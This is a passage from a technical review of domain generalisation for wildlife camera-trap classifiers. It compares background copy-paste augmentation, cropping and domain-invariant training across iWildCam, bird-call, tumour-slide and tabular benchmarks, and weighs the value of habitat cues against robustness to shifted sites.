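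Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of large pretrained models such as CLIP. The copies matched the originals on familiar data but were much less robust to shifts, especially on iWildCam. They argue that spurious correlations can't explain this, because the copies had good representations to imitate. That argument seems insufficient for iWildCam, because a copy trained only on images from the training cameras could reproduce the original's habitat signal from scene details, as the finite-domain effect predicts.

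Sites are still the real sample size when linearity is not assumed. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study general two-class classifiers and assume only that some classifier in the chosen family has a tolerable error at every site. They ask how many randomly drawn sites a learner needs to keep its error below a threshold at nearly all new ones. The answer depends on the size of the largest group of sites such that, for every way of splitting the group in two, some classifier in the family does well on one part and badly on the other. This size is finite for any family that is learnable in the usual sense. An ecologist can't use the theory to decide how many cameras to buy, because the general upper limit for a large neural network is far too high to be useful.

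### If scene details go with habitat

Theorem 2 assumes that scene attributes are independent of habitat. Suppose each of the 500 scene attributes had a correlation of 0.5 with the combination of habitat attributes that determines the label. Together, the scene attributes would reveal the habitat much better than the direct view does, and the best model's unexplained variance would fall from 0.091 to about 0.006. A model trained with randomised scene details could never get below 0.091. Its excess risk would therefore level off at about 0.085 as the number of sites grew, and a model trained the standard way would eventually overtake it.

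Such attributes wouldn't count as spurious under Gao and colleagues' definition, because they help to predict the label at new sites. Putting a useful cue in the wrong category loses a modest 0.085 here, much less than the 0.549 that standard training loses in the original example. But randomising everything would lose about 0.99, which is more than before.

Even when attributes are independent, removing a useless cue is harmless only with enough data. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that in linear regression with more parameters than examples, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with every label. It can also make the model more sensitive to other spurious features. Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming unlimited pictures.

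The theorems also assume that sites are independent. Fifty cameras from one project may share a camera model and a rule about bait, and for those scene details they count as one site. D in Theorem 1 can therefore be much smaller than the number of cameras.

### If new sites come from a different population

Theorem 4 is about a model that ignores habitat, but domain-invariant training may not produce one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) studies a method that looks for features on which the same predictor is best at every training site. In the paper's linear model, the method is certain to discard all site-dependent features only if there are more training sites than such features. With 200 sites and 505 features, it could keep some site-dependent ones. A designer who chose the method to protect against swapped animals might then lose some accuracy without getting the protection.

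All four theorems average over new sites from the training population, but some departures from that population don't change the ranking. If new sites have more extreme habitats but the same link between habitat and label, using habitat becomes more valuable. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) reports a similar result for another linear model, in which one predictor uses a proxy variable and another leaves it out. Shifting the mean of one of the variables changed the size of the proxy's advantage but never reversed it.

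At the settings above, the best model gives habitat a weight of 0.91, assuming that habitat is observed with noise variance σ² = 0.1. If the variance at new cameras is above 1.2, perhaps because fog hides the landscape, this model does worse than one that ignores habitat.

Reversing the link between habitat and label does the most damage. Suppose every habitat now predicts the opposite label, the linear version of swapping the animals of Kenya and Guatemala. Leaving out σ_ε² again, the risk is 1.0 for a model that ignores habitat, about 2.1 for the standard model and 3.7 for the model that was best at ordinary sites. This ranking is the opposite of the one in the table, and which matters more depends on how often such swaps happen.

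We can guarantee very little without an assumption about how new sites relate to old ones. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) let an opponent choose both the training sites and the new one. They consider all classifiers in a family that do acceptably well at every training site, and require only that the learner do about as well at the new site as the worst of these. If one classifier relies on habitat and another on the animal's coat, and both do acceptably well at every training site, the data give no reason to prefer either. After a swap, the learner can then fail as badly as the habitat classifier and still meet the guarantee. Ruling out the habitat classifier requires either a training site where habitat misleads or knowledge from outside the data.

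## Randomising scene details while keeping habitat

In the linear model, randomising scene details and leaving habitat alone gave the best results. The features of a photograph aren't listed separately, so Gao and colleagues had to do this indirectly. They cut the animal out of its picture and pasted it onto an empty frame from a camera that had recorded the same species. The trees, light and viewing angle then change from one training picture to the next, while the type of place stays roughly the same.

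### The copy-paste procedure

The method needs a segmentation mask for each picture, which is a grid with a one at every pixel that belongs to the animal and a zero everywhere else. The creators of the iWildCam data produced the masks automatically. They ran MegaDetector, a widely used model that draws boxes around animals, and then a second model that traces the outline of whatever object is in a box. Each time a picture comes up in training, the program does the following:

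1. With a probability chosen in advance, it continues to step 2. Otherwise it uses the picture as it is.
2. If the label is "empty", or if there are no suitable backgrounds, it leaves the picture unchanged.
3. It multiplies the picture by the mask, which keeps only the animal's pixels.
4. It picks an empty frame at random from a pool of backgrounds.
5. It pastes the animal onto that frame and keeps the original label.

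Gao and colleagues tuned the probability between 0.5 and 0.9, having found that altering only some of the pictures worked better. Backgrounds are plentiful, since 48,021 of the 129,809 training images are empty. The researchers compared three pools:

- All cameras: any empty training image. This is the cautious version.
- Same species: empty images from cameras that have recorded the species at least once. This is the targeted version.
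- Same country: empty images from the same country as the original. The researchers inferred countries from imprecise coordinates, which exist for only about half of the locations, and put all the other cameras in one group called "unknown country".

Suppose that ocelots appear at ten cameras, but the one with the forked tree supplies 90% of the ocelot pictures. If the ten cameras have equally many empty frames and the program pastes 70% of the time, the tree appears in 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%, of the ocelot pictures used in training. If it pastes 90% of the time, the share falls to 18%. Targeted pasting therefore weakens the link between the tree and the ocelot without removing it.

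The same-species pool leaves another accidental link in place. If no tapir ever passed the forked tree, the program never pastes a tapir there, so the tree remains evidence against tapirs. The same-country pool doesn't have this flaw, but it can move an animal from a forest to a savanna.

### The cost of ignoring habitat at new cameras

All models in this comparison were standard ResNet-50 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each method, Gao and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on the validation cameras, and trained it with five random seeds. The table gives the average macro F1, with standard errors in parentheses.

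| Background pool | Training cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.5 (0.4) | 30.2 (0.3) |
| All cameras | 47.1 (1.1) | 34.7 (0.5) |
| Same species | 50.2 (0.7) | 36.5 (0.4) |
| Same country | 49.3 (0.9) | 36.7 (0.7) |

Guarding against habitat changes lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. But the standard errors only cover random variation in training. All the models were tested on the same 48 cameras, and only ten settings were tried for each method, so repeating the experiment with other cameras could give a noticeably different drop.

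Gao and colleagues included the same-country pool to check that the same-species pool preserves habitat, and they took the nearly equal scores as a sign that it does. But Kenya has both forest and savanna, and the same-country pool did just as well despite mixing them. The classifier may therefore gain mainly from recognising which part of the world an image comes from. Swapping the animals of Kenya and Guatemala would break that same cue.

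If so, a team that works in one country loses less by being cautious. For a project within a single habitat, the cautious and targeted versions are nearly the same. Before 2023, researchers had already pasted animals onto arbitrary backgrounds in a smaller dataset with only one habitat.

The cautious version may not have ignored habitat completely. Suppose there are equal numbers of elephants and tapirs, with all the elephants in savanna and all the tapirs in forest. If the program pastes animals onto backgrounds drawn equally from both habitats 70% of the time, 65% of the elephants and 35% of the tapirs end up in savanna. An animal in savanna is then still nearly twice as likely to be an elephant as a tapir. The odds are three to one at a pasting probability of 0.5, and 1.2 to one at 0.9.

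Even with this much randomisation, a network could still learn to use habitat by detecting which pictures were pasted together. Cut-out animals often have visible edges, so the network can learn to ignore the landscape when those edges are present and rely on it when they are absent. Real photographs never have such edges, so the network would use habitat in every picture in deployment.

The 1.8 points may therefore understate how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring habitat entirely. They may also overstate it, because an animal from a dry savanna looks unnatural in a wet forest, and training on unnatural pictures can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to habitat. Gao and colleagues did not test the cautious model's protection against swapped animals, but if the model still used habitat, that protection may also have been small.

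### Other training methods on the same data

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on several methods that don't involve cutting out animals.

| Method | What it does | Training cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Applies random distortions, such as rotations and colour changes | 48.9 (0.2) | 33.3 (0.2) |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of the picture | 47.9 (0.7) | 32.6 (0.4) |
| MixUp | Blends two pictures and their labels | 45.5 (0.6) | 28.9 (0.3) |
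| CutMix | Replaces a rectangle in one picture with part of another | 45.2 (0.7) | 28.4 (0.5) |
| LISA | Applies MixUp or CutMix to pictures of one species from different cameras | 45.4 (0.7) | 29.6 (0.4) |
| DeepCORAL | Penalises differences between cameras in the averages and correlations of internal features | 42.4 (1.2) | 30.3 (0.6) |
| CDAN | Trains the classifier to defeat a second network that guesses the camera | 41.2 (0.6) | 28.6 (0.2) |
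| IRM | Looks for features on which one predictor is best at every camera | 39.4 (0.4) | 27.8 (0.1) |

DeepCORAL, IRM and CDAN are forms of domain-invariant training that add a penalty. At new cameras, IRM and CDAN scored below standard training, and DeepCORAL only equalled it. All three lost four to seven points at the training cameras. A designer could have chosen any of them for the same reason as the cautious pasting, so the 4.5 points gained by that pasting are weak evidence that caution helps in general.

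These methods narrow the gap between familiar and new cameras. IRM has the smallest gap of all the ResNet-50 models, 11.6 points compared with 16.3 for standard training, but this is because its score at the training cameras is so low. It also has the lowest score at new cameras, so the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness.

Pasting onto all backgrounds improved scores by 4.5 points at new cameras but by only 0.6 at the training cameras, which is within the noise. A method that removes reliance on scene details should produce that pattern, because scene details help only at familiar cameras. RandAugment, which doesn't target the background, improved scores at both, by 3.1 points at new cameras and 2.4 at the training cameras. This difference suggests that more varied pictures don't account for much of pasting's gain over standard training.

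Gao and colleagues report that, across many models, scores at the training cameras predict scores at new ones along a straight line. RandAugment and the other generic methods move a model along this line, while same-species pasting raises its score at new cameras above what the line predicts.

The absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest, because CLIP fine-tuned in the standard way had already reached 43.5 (0.7) at new cameras by 2023, seven points more than the best ResNet-50. Better pretraining raised the score more than any method in the two tables. Same-species pasting raised CLIP's score to 45.5 (0.3), so removing scene details still helped a stronger model. But the researchers did not fine-tune CLIP with the all-camera pool, so we can't tell whether ignoring habitat lowers a stronger model's accuracy less. The loss might be smaller, because a better classifier recognises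 more animals without help from the habitat, or larger, because it can learn more from a landscape.

### How pasting can fail

Most copy-paste failures follow from its steps. If the mask misses the animal, step 5 produces an empty landscape labelled "ocelot", and the classifier learns to name an ocelot where there isn't one. If the mask is too large, it carries a strip of the old scene into the new picture, perhaps including part of the forked tree. Detectors are most likely to make these errors when the animal is blurred, distant or camouflaged, which is also when habitat is most useful.

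Labelling mistakes have the same effect as a missed animal. People often give every picture in a burst the same label, even if the animal appears in only one or two frames. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) ran a detector on public camera-trap pictures and found that many with a species label were empty, mainly for this reason. A designer can avoid the worst effects by leaving a picture unaltered when its mask is empty or implausibly small.

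Pasted edges cause a different problem. The program never pastes anything into a picture labelled "empty", so a visible edge always means an animal is present. A classifier that learns to rely on edges may wrongly label ordinary pictures of animals as empty. The pictures left unaltered in step 1 counteract this, because they include animals without edges. The program also doesn't match the lighting, so it can put a grey animal from an infrared night picture into a colourful daytime scene. This weakens the link between species and time of day, even though that link would have held at new sites.

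For a species recorded at only one camera, the same-species pool contains only that camera's empty frames. The program then pastes the animal back onto the scene it came from, so the classifier can still use the forked tree as a cue. If the camera has no empty frames, the program does nothing. Targeted pasting thus helps rare species least, though they count as much as common ones in macro F1. Using backgrounds from the whole country in these cases would give rare species some protection.

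A single labelling error can also distort the same-species pool. Suppose jaguars appear at several forest cameras with 1,000 empty frames in total, and one leopard is mislabelled as a jaguar at a Kenyan camera with 3,000 empty frames. All of that camera's empty frames would join the jaguar pool. Because the program picks frames at random, regardless of camera, about three-quarters of the pasted jaguars would end up in Kenyan savanna. Requiring several records of a species before admitting a camera would prevent this, but would further shrink the pools of rare species. Picking a camera at random first, and then one of its frames, would reduce the number of jaguars pasted into savanna.

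### Cropping the background away

Many working systems remove most of the habitat by giving the classifier only a crop around the detected animal. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* treats this as best practice. Fergus reports that cropping is now widely used and cites *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024), which compared crops with whole images on a large dataset and found that cropping raised macro F1 by around 25%.

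In their Borneo study, Norman and colleagues trained on pictures from all five levels of forest disturbance. The mean F1 at left-out cameras was 0.47 with whole pictures and 0.77 when they cropped the pictures for both training and testing. Both sets have to be cropped, because a classifier trained on crops did much worse on whole pictures.

This can be consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, even though a tight crop discards most of the habitat, because cropping also removes scene details and enlarges the animal. When a whole picture is shrunk to 256 pixels, the size Norman and colleagues used, an animal that fills a tenth of its width is only about 26 pixels wide. If they crop to the animal first, it can fill all 256. The gains from removing scene details and enlarging the animal can easily exceed the loss from removing habitat. Gao and colleagues kept the animal the same size and randomised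 scene details in both versions, so their 1.8 points are closer to the effect of habitat alone.

Two papers that report gains from cropping explain them differently. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) attributes the gain to removing the background, which lets the classifier focus on the animal. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), which found average accuracy gains of 5 to 10 points on three datasets, mentions the extra detail that cropping provides.

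There is evidence that cropping helps both by enlarging the animal and by removing scene details. If enlargement were the only reason, cropping should help about as much at familiar cameras as at new ones. In Borneo, it raised F1 by 0.30 at left-out cameras, but only from about 0.74 to 0.87 on new pictures from the training cameras. The comparison is rough, because the 0.74 comes from training on four disturbance levels and the two tests had somewhat different species. Still, the difference suggests that removing scene details accounts for a good part of the gain.

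*Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) tested enlargement more directly, using three types of network to detect signs of leprosy in camera-trap pictures. Raising the resolution of the whole picture from 224 to 896 pixels a side brought modest gains for two of them, but cropping did better at both resolutions for all three. Enlargement could still be the main reason cropping helped, since an animal that fills less than a quarter of the picture's width has fewer pixels at 896 than in a 224-pixel crop. Detecting leprosy also differs from naming species, and there is little reason to expect habitat to help with it.

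Habitat also could not have helped much in Norman and colleagues' data, because it could not rule out any species there. In iWildCam, habitat can rule out elephants in a picture from Guatemala, so cropping out the background could reduce accuracy more.

The main comparison also favoured cropping because it left out pictures in which MegaDetector missed an animal that people had seen. Often only a leg or a tail was visible. Including these pictures, and counting them as errors for the cropped system, lowered its accuracy by 5 points. The whole-image classifier could still guess, and lost only 1 point. The gain from cropping is far larger than this difference. But a habitat cue could help when only a tail is visible, and the cropped system gives its classifier no chance to use one.

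Crops don't remove the background completely, either. They keep the lighting, the viewing angle and the ground around the animal. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, a classifier trained on crops was still around 15% less accurate at new locations. In Borneo, F1 at unseen disturbance levels rose from 0.62 to 0.73 when the cropped training pictures covered four levels instead of one, with the same number of pictures.

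Some systems deliberately keep more of the surroundings. The system Fergus tested in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi uses square crops padded by 20% of the longer side of the box. Suppose the crop is 1.2 times as wide as the box. At least 31% of the crop then lies outside the box if the box is square, and 65% if it is twice as wide as it is high, as it might be for a walking antelope. The system's good results at unfamiliar sites therefore aren't evidence that habitat is useless, because its crops included some habitat.

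A team that already uses crops could adapt the pasting experiment by pasting animals onto same-species backgrounds in one version and all-camera backgrounds in another, then cropping both with some padding. The animal would be large in both versions, so the difference between their scores would show how much a modern system gains from the habitat left in the crop.

### Later ways of specifying what to ignore

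Copy-paste needs a mask for every animal and someone who knows which features matter. Three later methods are each designed to avoid one of these requirements.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, avoid masks by mixing whole pictures. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The phases mostly carry shapes and outlines, and the amplitudes carry overall appearance, such as contrast and colour. To alter picture x₁, the program takes a picture x₂ from another training camera and mixes part of the amplitudes,

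A = (1 − λ)A₁ + λA₂,

where λ is a random number. It then rebuilds a picture x_f from the mixed amplitudes and the original phases of x₁. Separately, it blends the pixels of the two pictures into x_p = (1 − λ₁)x₁ + λ₁x₂. The final training picture is (1 − λ₂)x_f + λ₂x_p, with λ₁ and λ₂ chosen by tuning.

With this mixing, the network reached a macro F1 of 36.3 at new iWildCam cameras, practically the same as same-species pasting, compared with 31.2 without it. Mixing only amplitudes gave 34.2 and blending only pixels gave 29.1, so most of the benefit comes from the amplitudes. The network was again a ResNet-50, but its pretraining differed from that used by Gao and colleagues, so small differences from their scores mean little.

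Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that "background habitat often doesn't provide useful information for classification". They didn't test this, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend that models use features like habitat. Their scores don't show whether habitat helps, because mixing amplitudes changes the colour of a forest but leaves the outlines of its trees, so a classifier trained this way can probably still recognise a forest.

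They also measured how each kind of augmentation changes the training pictures, by training small classifiers to tell two groups of pictures apart. Without augmentation, the error in separating pictures of one species taken by two different cameras was 0.7%. After copy-paste it was 25.4%, which is direct evidence that pasting hides which camera took a picture. Pictures of different species at one camera were still easy to separate, with an error of 3.1%. RandAugment hid the camera almost as well, with an error of 22.4%, but it also made different species harder to separate, with an error of 12.5%. This may be why it helped less at new cameras.

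*Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network's description of each picture instead of the picture itself. This description consists of a few thousand numbers, called channels. The method multiplies each channel by a learned weight between 0 and 1. It rewards weights that keep information about the species and penalises weights that keep information about the camera. To do this, it estimates mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A further penalty keeps most of the weights small.

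As in other domain-invariant training, the penalty applies to both habitat and scene details, but it doesn't necessarily remove them equally. Suppose that 243 cameras each supply the same number of pictures, with half of all the pictures from savanna and half from forest. Identifying the camera takes 7.9 bits of information, and habitat supplies only 1 of them. A moderate penalty might remove most of the other 6.9 bits but keep habitat, which adds little to the penalty and helps identify the species. A strong penalty would also remove habitat and eventually information about the animals, because different cameras record different species.

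Pei and colleagues' channel weights improved the iWildCam scores of four robust training objectives, including IRM. The objectives scored between 31.1 and 33.1 with the weights, and 28.5 to 28.8 when they started from a network trained in the standard way. Pei and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so these scores aren't comparable with the 36.5 for same-species pasting. In the pictures they show, their network attends to the animal, while the standard one attends partly to the surroundings. We can't tell from a few pictures how much their network relies on habitat, and they didn't measure it.

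Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, let the designer specify what to ignore by example. The designer supplies pairs of pictures that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same bird in front of land and in front of water. A pretrained network turns each picture into a list of numbers, z, and δ is the difference between the two lists in a pair. With k pairs, the method calculates

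Σ = (1/k) × [δ₁δ₁ᵀ + … + δ_kδ_kᵀ],

a table of how the features vary within pairs. It finds the r directions in which they vary most, removes those directions from every z, and then trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. That classifier cannot respond to any change along the removed directions.

Unlike the iWildCam experiments, the tests of GRIT include pictures with misleading backgrounds. On composite pictures of land birds and water birds, standard training was 52.7% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. With 240 pairs, GRIT raised this to 70.1%. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's approach, which penalises different predictions within a pair, reached 66.8%. Ignoring a misleading background can therefore help a great deal, at least in artificial pictures where the background often misleads.

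Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In pictures of cars where both the background and a nearby object were linked to the type of car, Bai and colleagues first used only pairs with different backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 88.5% on pictures with a misleading background, but fell from 76.0% to 68.4% on those with a misleading object. When they used the same number of pairs but varied the background in half and the object in the other half, accuracy on the worst combination was 71.9%, compared with 56.7% for background pairs alone. A classifier that has learned to ignore habitat might similarly rely more on the make of the camera.

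For camera traps, the designer could make the pairs by pasting the same ocelot into images from two forest cameras, which would make the method remove scene details. Pasting it into a forest image and a savanna image would make the method remove habitat as well. The pairs must be accurate, because errors in them can make the method discard useful information. If r, the number of removed directions, is too small, some scene details remain. If it is too large, the method may start to remove habitat even though both images in every pair show the same habitat. Bai and colleagues choose r by accuracy on validation data, so a designer who validates only on ordinary cameras will tend to choose a value that suits ordinary shifts.

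## Whether the same cost appears in other data and with other robust methods

The 1.8-point loss from pasting animals onto backgrounds from every camera was measured on one dataset, with one way of making a model ignore habitat. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with bird calls, and other researchers have tested robust methods on medical slides, tables of personal data, coloured digits and everyday photographs. These methods lower accuracy in some tests and greatly improve it in others, depending mainly on whether the ignored cue still predicts the label in the test data.

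### Bird calls

Ornithologists use classifiers to identify birds in recordings from microphones left outdoors. Gao and colleagues collected 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in the northeastern United States, the southwestern Amazon basin and Hawai'i, with each microphone counting as one site. Each clip contains one of 31 species or no bird. Nine microphones supplied the training clips and the other three the out-of-domain test clips. The classifier receives each clip as a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other, so the researchers could cut out calls and paste them much as they had pasted animals.

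A particular microphone's noise is a scene detail. Amazonian insect calls work like a habitat cue, because they reveal the region and the three regions have almost no species in common. The cautious version pasted each bird call onto a birdless recording from any region, while the targeted version used only recordings from the same region. Both also varied the spectrogram's colours to imitate different volume settings. The table gives the average macro F1 over 20 random seeds, with standard errors in parentheses.

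| Training method | Training microphones | New microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.0 (0.5) | 27.8 (1.2) |
| Calls pasted onto recordings from all regions | 76.0 (0.3) | 33.7 (1.0) |
| Calls pasted onto recordings from the same region | 75.6 (0.3) | 37.8 (1.0) |

The methods rank the same at new microphones as they did for camera traps, but the cautious version trailed the one that keeps the region by 4.1 points, more than twice the earlier gap. This is probably because knowing the region rules out most of the species. As before, the cautious version did better than standard training. At the training microphones, keeping the region made no difference, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix that it helped there too.

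Filtering out background noise, such as insect sounds and microphone hum, is the closest equivalent to cropping a photograph. It raised macro F1 at new microphones to 31.6. Three forms of domain-invariant training (IRM, DeepCORAL and CDAN) scored between 27.0 and 28.3, about the same as standard training.

The researchers also checked that the clips from the new microphones weren't simply harder. A model trained on 365 clips from those microphones reached 51.9 on other clips from them, while a model trained on the original nine microphones reached only 23.9 on the same clips. But the researchers tested on only three new microphones, and the standard errors don't account for which microphones were chosen, so the true drop in accuracy could be well above or below 4.1 points.

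### Tumour slides

Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues' tumour-detection dataset, consists of small patches from microscope slides, and the classifier has to decide whether each one contains a tumour. The sites are hospitals, which stain their slides in slightly different colours. At the three training hospitals, colour happens to correlate with the label, so a model can lower its training error by using a colour threshold. Colour thus corresponds to the forked tree. The form of the cells also varies between hospitals, but it indicates a tumour at all of them.

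The targeted augmentation, stain colour jitter, converts each pixel's colour into amounts of dye. It multiplies these by random numbers close to 1, adds small random numbers and converts the result back into a colour. The shapes of the cells stay the same. With this augmentation, accuracy at a new hospital rose from 65.2% to 90.5%. Guessing would give 50%. RandAugment's generic distortions reached 75.3%, and three kinds of domain-invariant training scored between 62.3% and 64.5%.

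This is strong evidence that randomising the right cue helps, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost through caution. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a version that randomised the form of the cells as well as the colour, like the all-regions version for bird calls. The domain-invariant methods can't substitute for that version, because their scores were within three points of standard training, with standard errors of about the same size, and we can't tell from a score which features a method suppressed.

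The benefit of jitter also depends heavily on the network's starting point. The 25-point gain was for a network trained from scratch. With CLIP, adding jitter to standard fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

### Using only causal features

Another cautious approach is to give a model only the features that cause the outcome it predicts. The usual argument is that causes keep their effects when the domain changes, while other correlations may not hold. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

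They sorted the features of each task by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider group, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, they classed education and past smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it.

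In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less from the training domains to the new ones with all features than with causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, and there the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

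The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. These included two tasks in which a model that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly in new domains.

Some of the accuracy lost by using only causal features comes from leaving out real causes, not from guarding against shifts. In the hospital mortality task, the causal group had 5 of the 7,491 available features, so it must have left out many of them. The arguably causal group, with 1,445 features, is a fairer test. Methods that search for stable relationships automatically, including IRM, did no better than this group in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them.

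Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory behind causal prediction. It shows that a model using all the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error if an opponent can change the features without limit but can't change how the causes produce the outcome. This worst-case error resembles the adversarial loss of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen. When the opponent can make only small changes, a model that also uses other features can have a much lower error. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift.

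*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) makes two replies, one of which is that the result is unsurprising because many non-causal features are stable across domains and therefore useful. This supports Gao and colleagues' approach of sorting cues by whether they will hold at new sites rather than by whether they are causes.

The other reply is that several of the chosen causal features had an unstable relationship with the outcome, and that the study should have checked for this before including them. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions of causal prediction failed, but not whether causal prediction works when they hold. This is fair, and Nastl and Hardt largely agree. But it doesn't help a designer much, because checking stability requires data from several domains, and a relationship that held in all of them could still fail in the next.

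Nastl and Hardt also mention data on which causal methods have shown promise, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. Habitat hardly varies in those pictures, so a method that ignores the background loses little information about habitat.

### When the cue is reversed

Guarding against a cue helps most when the cue's relation to the label reverses in the test data. The standard example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are flipped, so a classifier that recognises every digit is right 75% of the time. The digits are also coloured, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training, if the two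 domains are the same size, and 10% of the time in the test.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, report results for several methods. VREx penalises differences in average loss between domains. Fishr penalises differences between the domains' gradients, which are the directions in which training on each domain would move the model's parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Training pictures | Colour reversed | No colour |
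|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.5 | 14.2 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 71.5 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| VREx | 72.1 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Fishr | 71.3 | 69.2 | 70.4 |

Compared with standard training, Fishr is 15 points less accurate when colour behaves as it did in training and 55 points more accurate when colour is reversed. If these were the only two cases, Fishr would be more accurate on average if reversals occurred more than about 22% of the time. For perfect shape and colour classifiers, the threshold would be 13%. Both thresholds are far above any plausible frequency of a swap between the animals of Kenya and Guatemala, although the threshold for camera traps would be different.

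The last column shows that the standard model had also learned the shapes, since it did as well as the guarded models when colour was missing. It failed in the reversed test because it gave colour more weight than shape.

A designer who chose between these methods using more data like the training pictures would pick standard training. Data in which the cue misleads would help much more. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes experiments that added another domain to ColoredMNIST. The methods still did far worse in their worst domain than in a typical one when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, but the gap was much smaller when colour was mostly reversed there.

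Waterbirds uses a more natural cue, the background. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and placed them on land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds are on land and water birds are on water. In the test pictures, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background is misleading half the time. The 17-point gain that Bai and colleagues obtained with GRIT on composites of this kind was in accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. That score does not depend on how rare the combination is, so it doesn't show whether the gain outweighs any accuracy lost on more common combinations.

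Reversals do occur outside artificial datasets. Nastl and Hardt cite research on predicting which pneumonia patients will die. In hospital records, patients who also had asthma died less often because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned this link could classify asthma patients as low-risk and lead to their being sent home without the treatment that had kept them alive. Using the model this way would itself break the link between asthma and survival, so a designer can predict the failure and guard against it.

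### What benchmarks can and can't measure

In most comparisons, methods meant to prevent reliance on unstable cues haven't beaten standard training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that standard training, when done carefully, matched the best of them.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such results reflect the benchmarks more than the methods. Many benchmarks contain no shift that makes the unstable cues harmful, so a model gains nothing by ignoring them. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can reveal the benefit of ignoring a cue only if the cue's link to the label is reversed or much weaker in the new domains.

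The coloured digits show why. Suppose a model that used shape was right 75% of the time. If colour agreed with the label in 80% of the test pictures, a model that used colour would score 80%, beating the shape model despite relying on the unstable cue. If that agreement fell to 60%, the colour model would score 60% and the shape model would do better, even though the link between colour and label had only weakened.

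If a cue helps in training but hurts in testing, models that rely on it more should have higher in-domain accuracy and lower out-of-domain accuracy. But in most leading benchmarks, models with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher out-of-domain accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't measure the value of removing unstable cues.

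Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. Habitat still helps at the iWildCam test cameras, as it would at most new cameras, so the benchmark is suitable for measuring accuracy under ordinary shifts but not protection against swapped animals. The conclusion also seems too strong for scene details. Same-species pasting raised the iWildCam score above the line, so the benchmark did show the value of removing some unreliable cues.

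Average accuracy can also hide the effect of harmful cues. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the test set.

Because the search selects for this pattern, a few such examples would mean little. Wrong labels could also produce it, since a better model would more often give the true species and be marked wrong. But the researchers report that the examples in a group share recognisable features, which random labelling errors wouldn't explain. For a camera-trap team, such a group might consist of animals outside their usual habitat, and a gain on the other pictures could hide a loss on these.

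Salaudeen is particularly concerned about high-stakes uses. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, he objects to assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. The benchmark results don't justify that assumption, but they also don't show that a cautious model would be more accurate on average.

### Over-invariance

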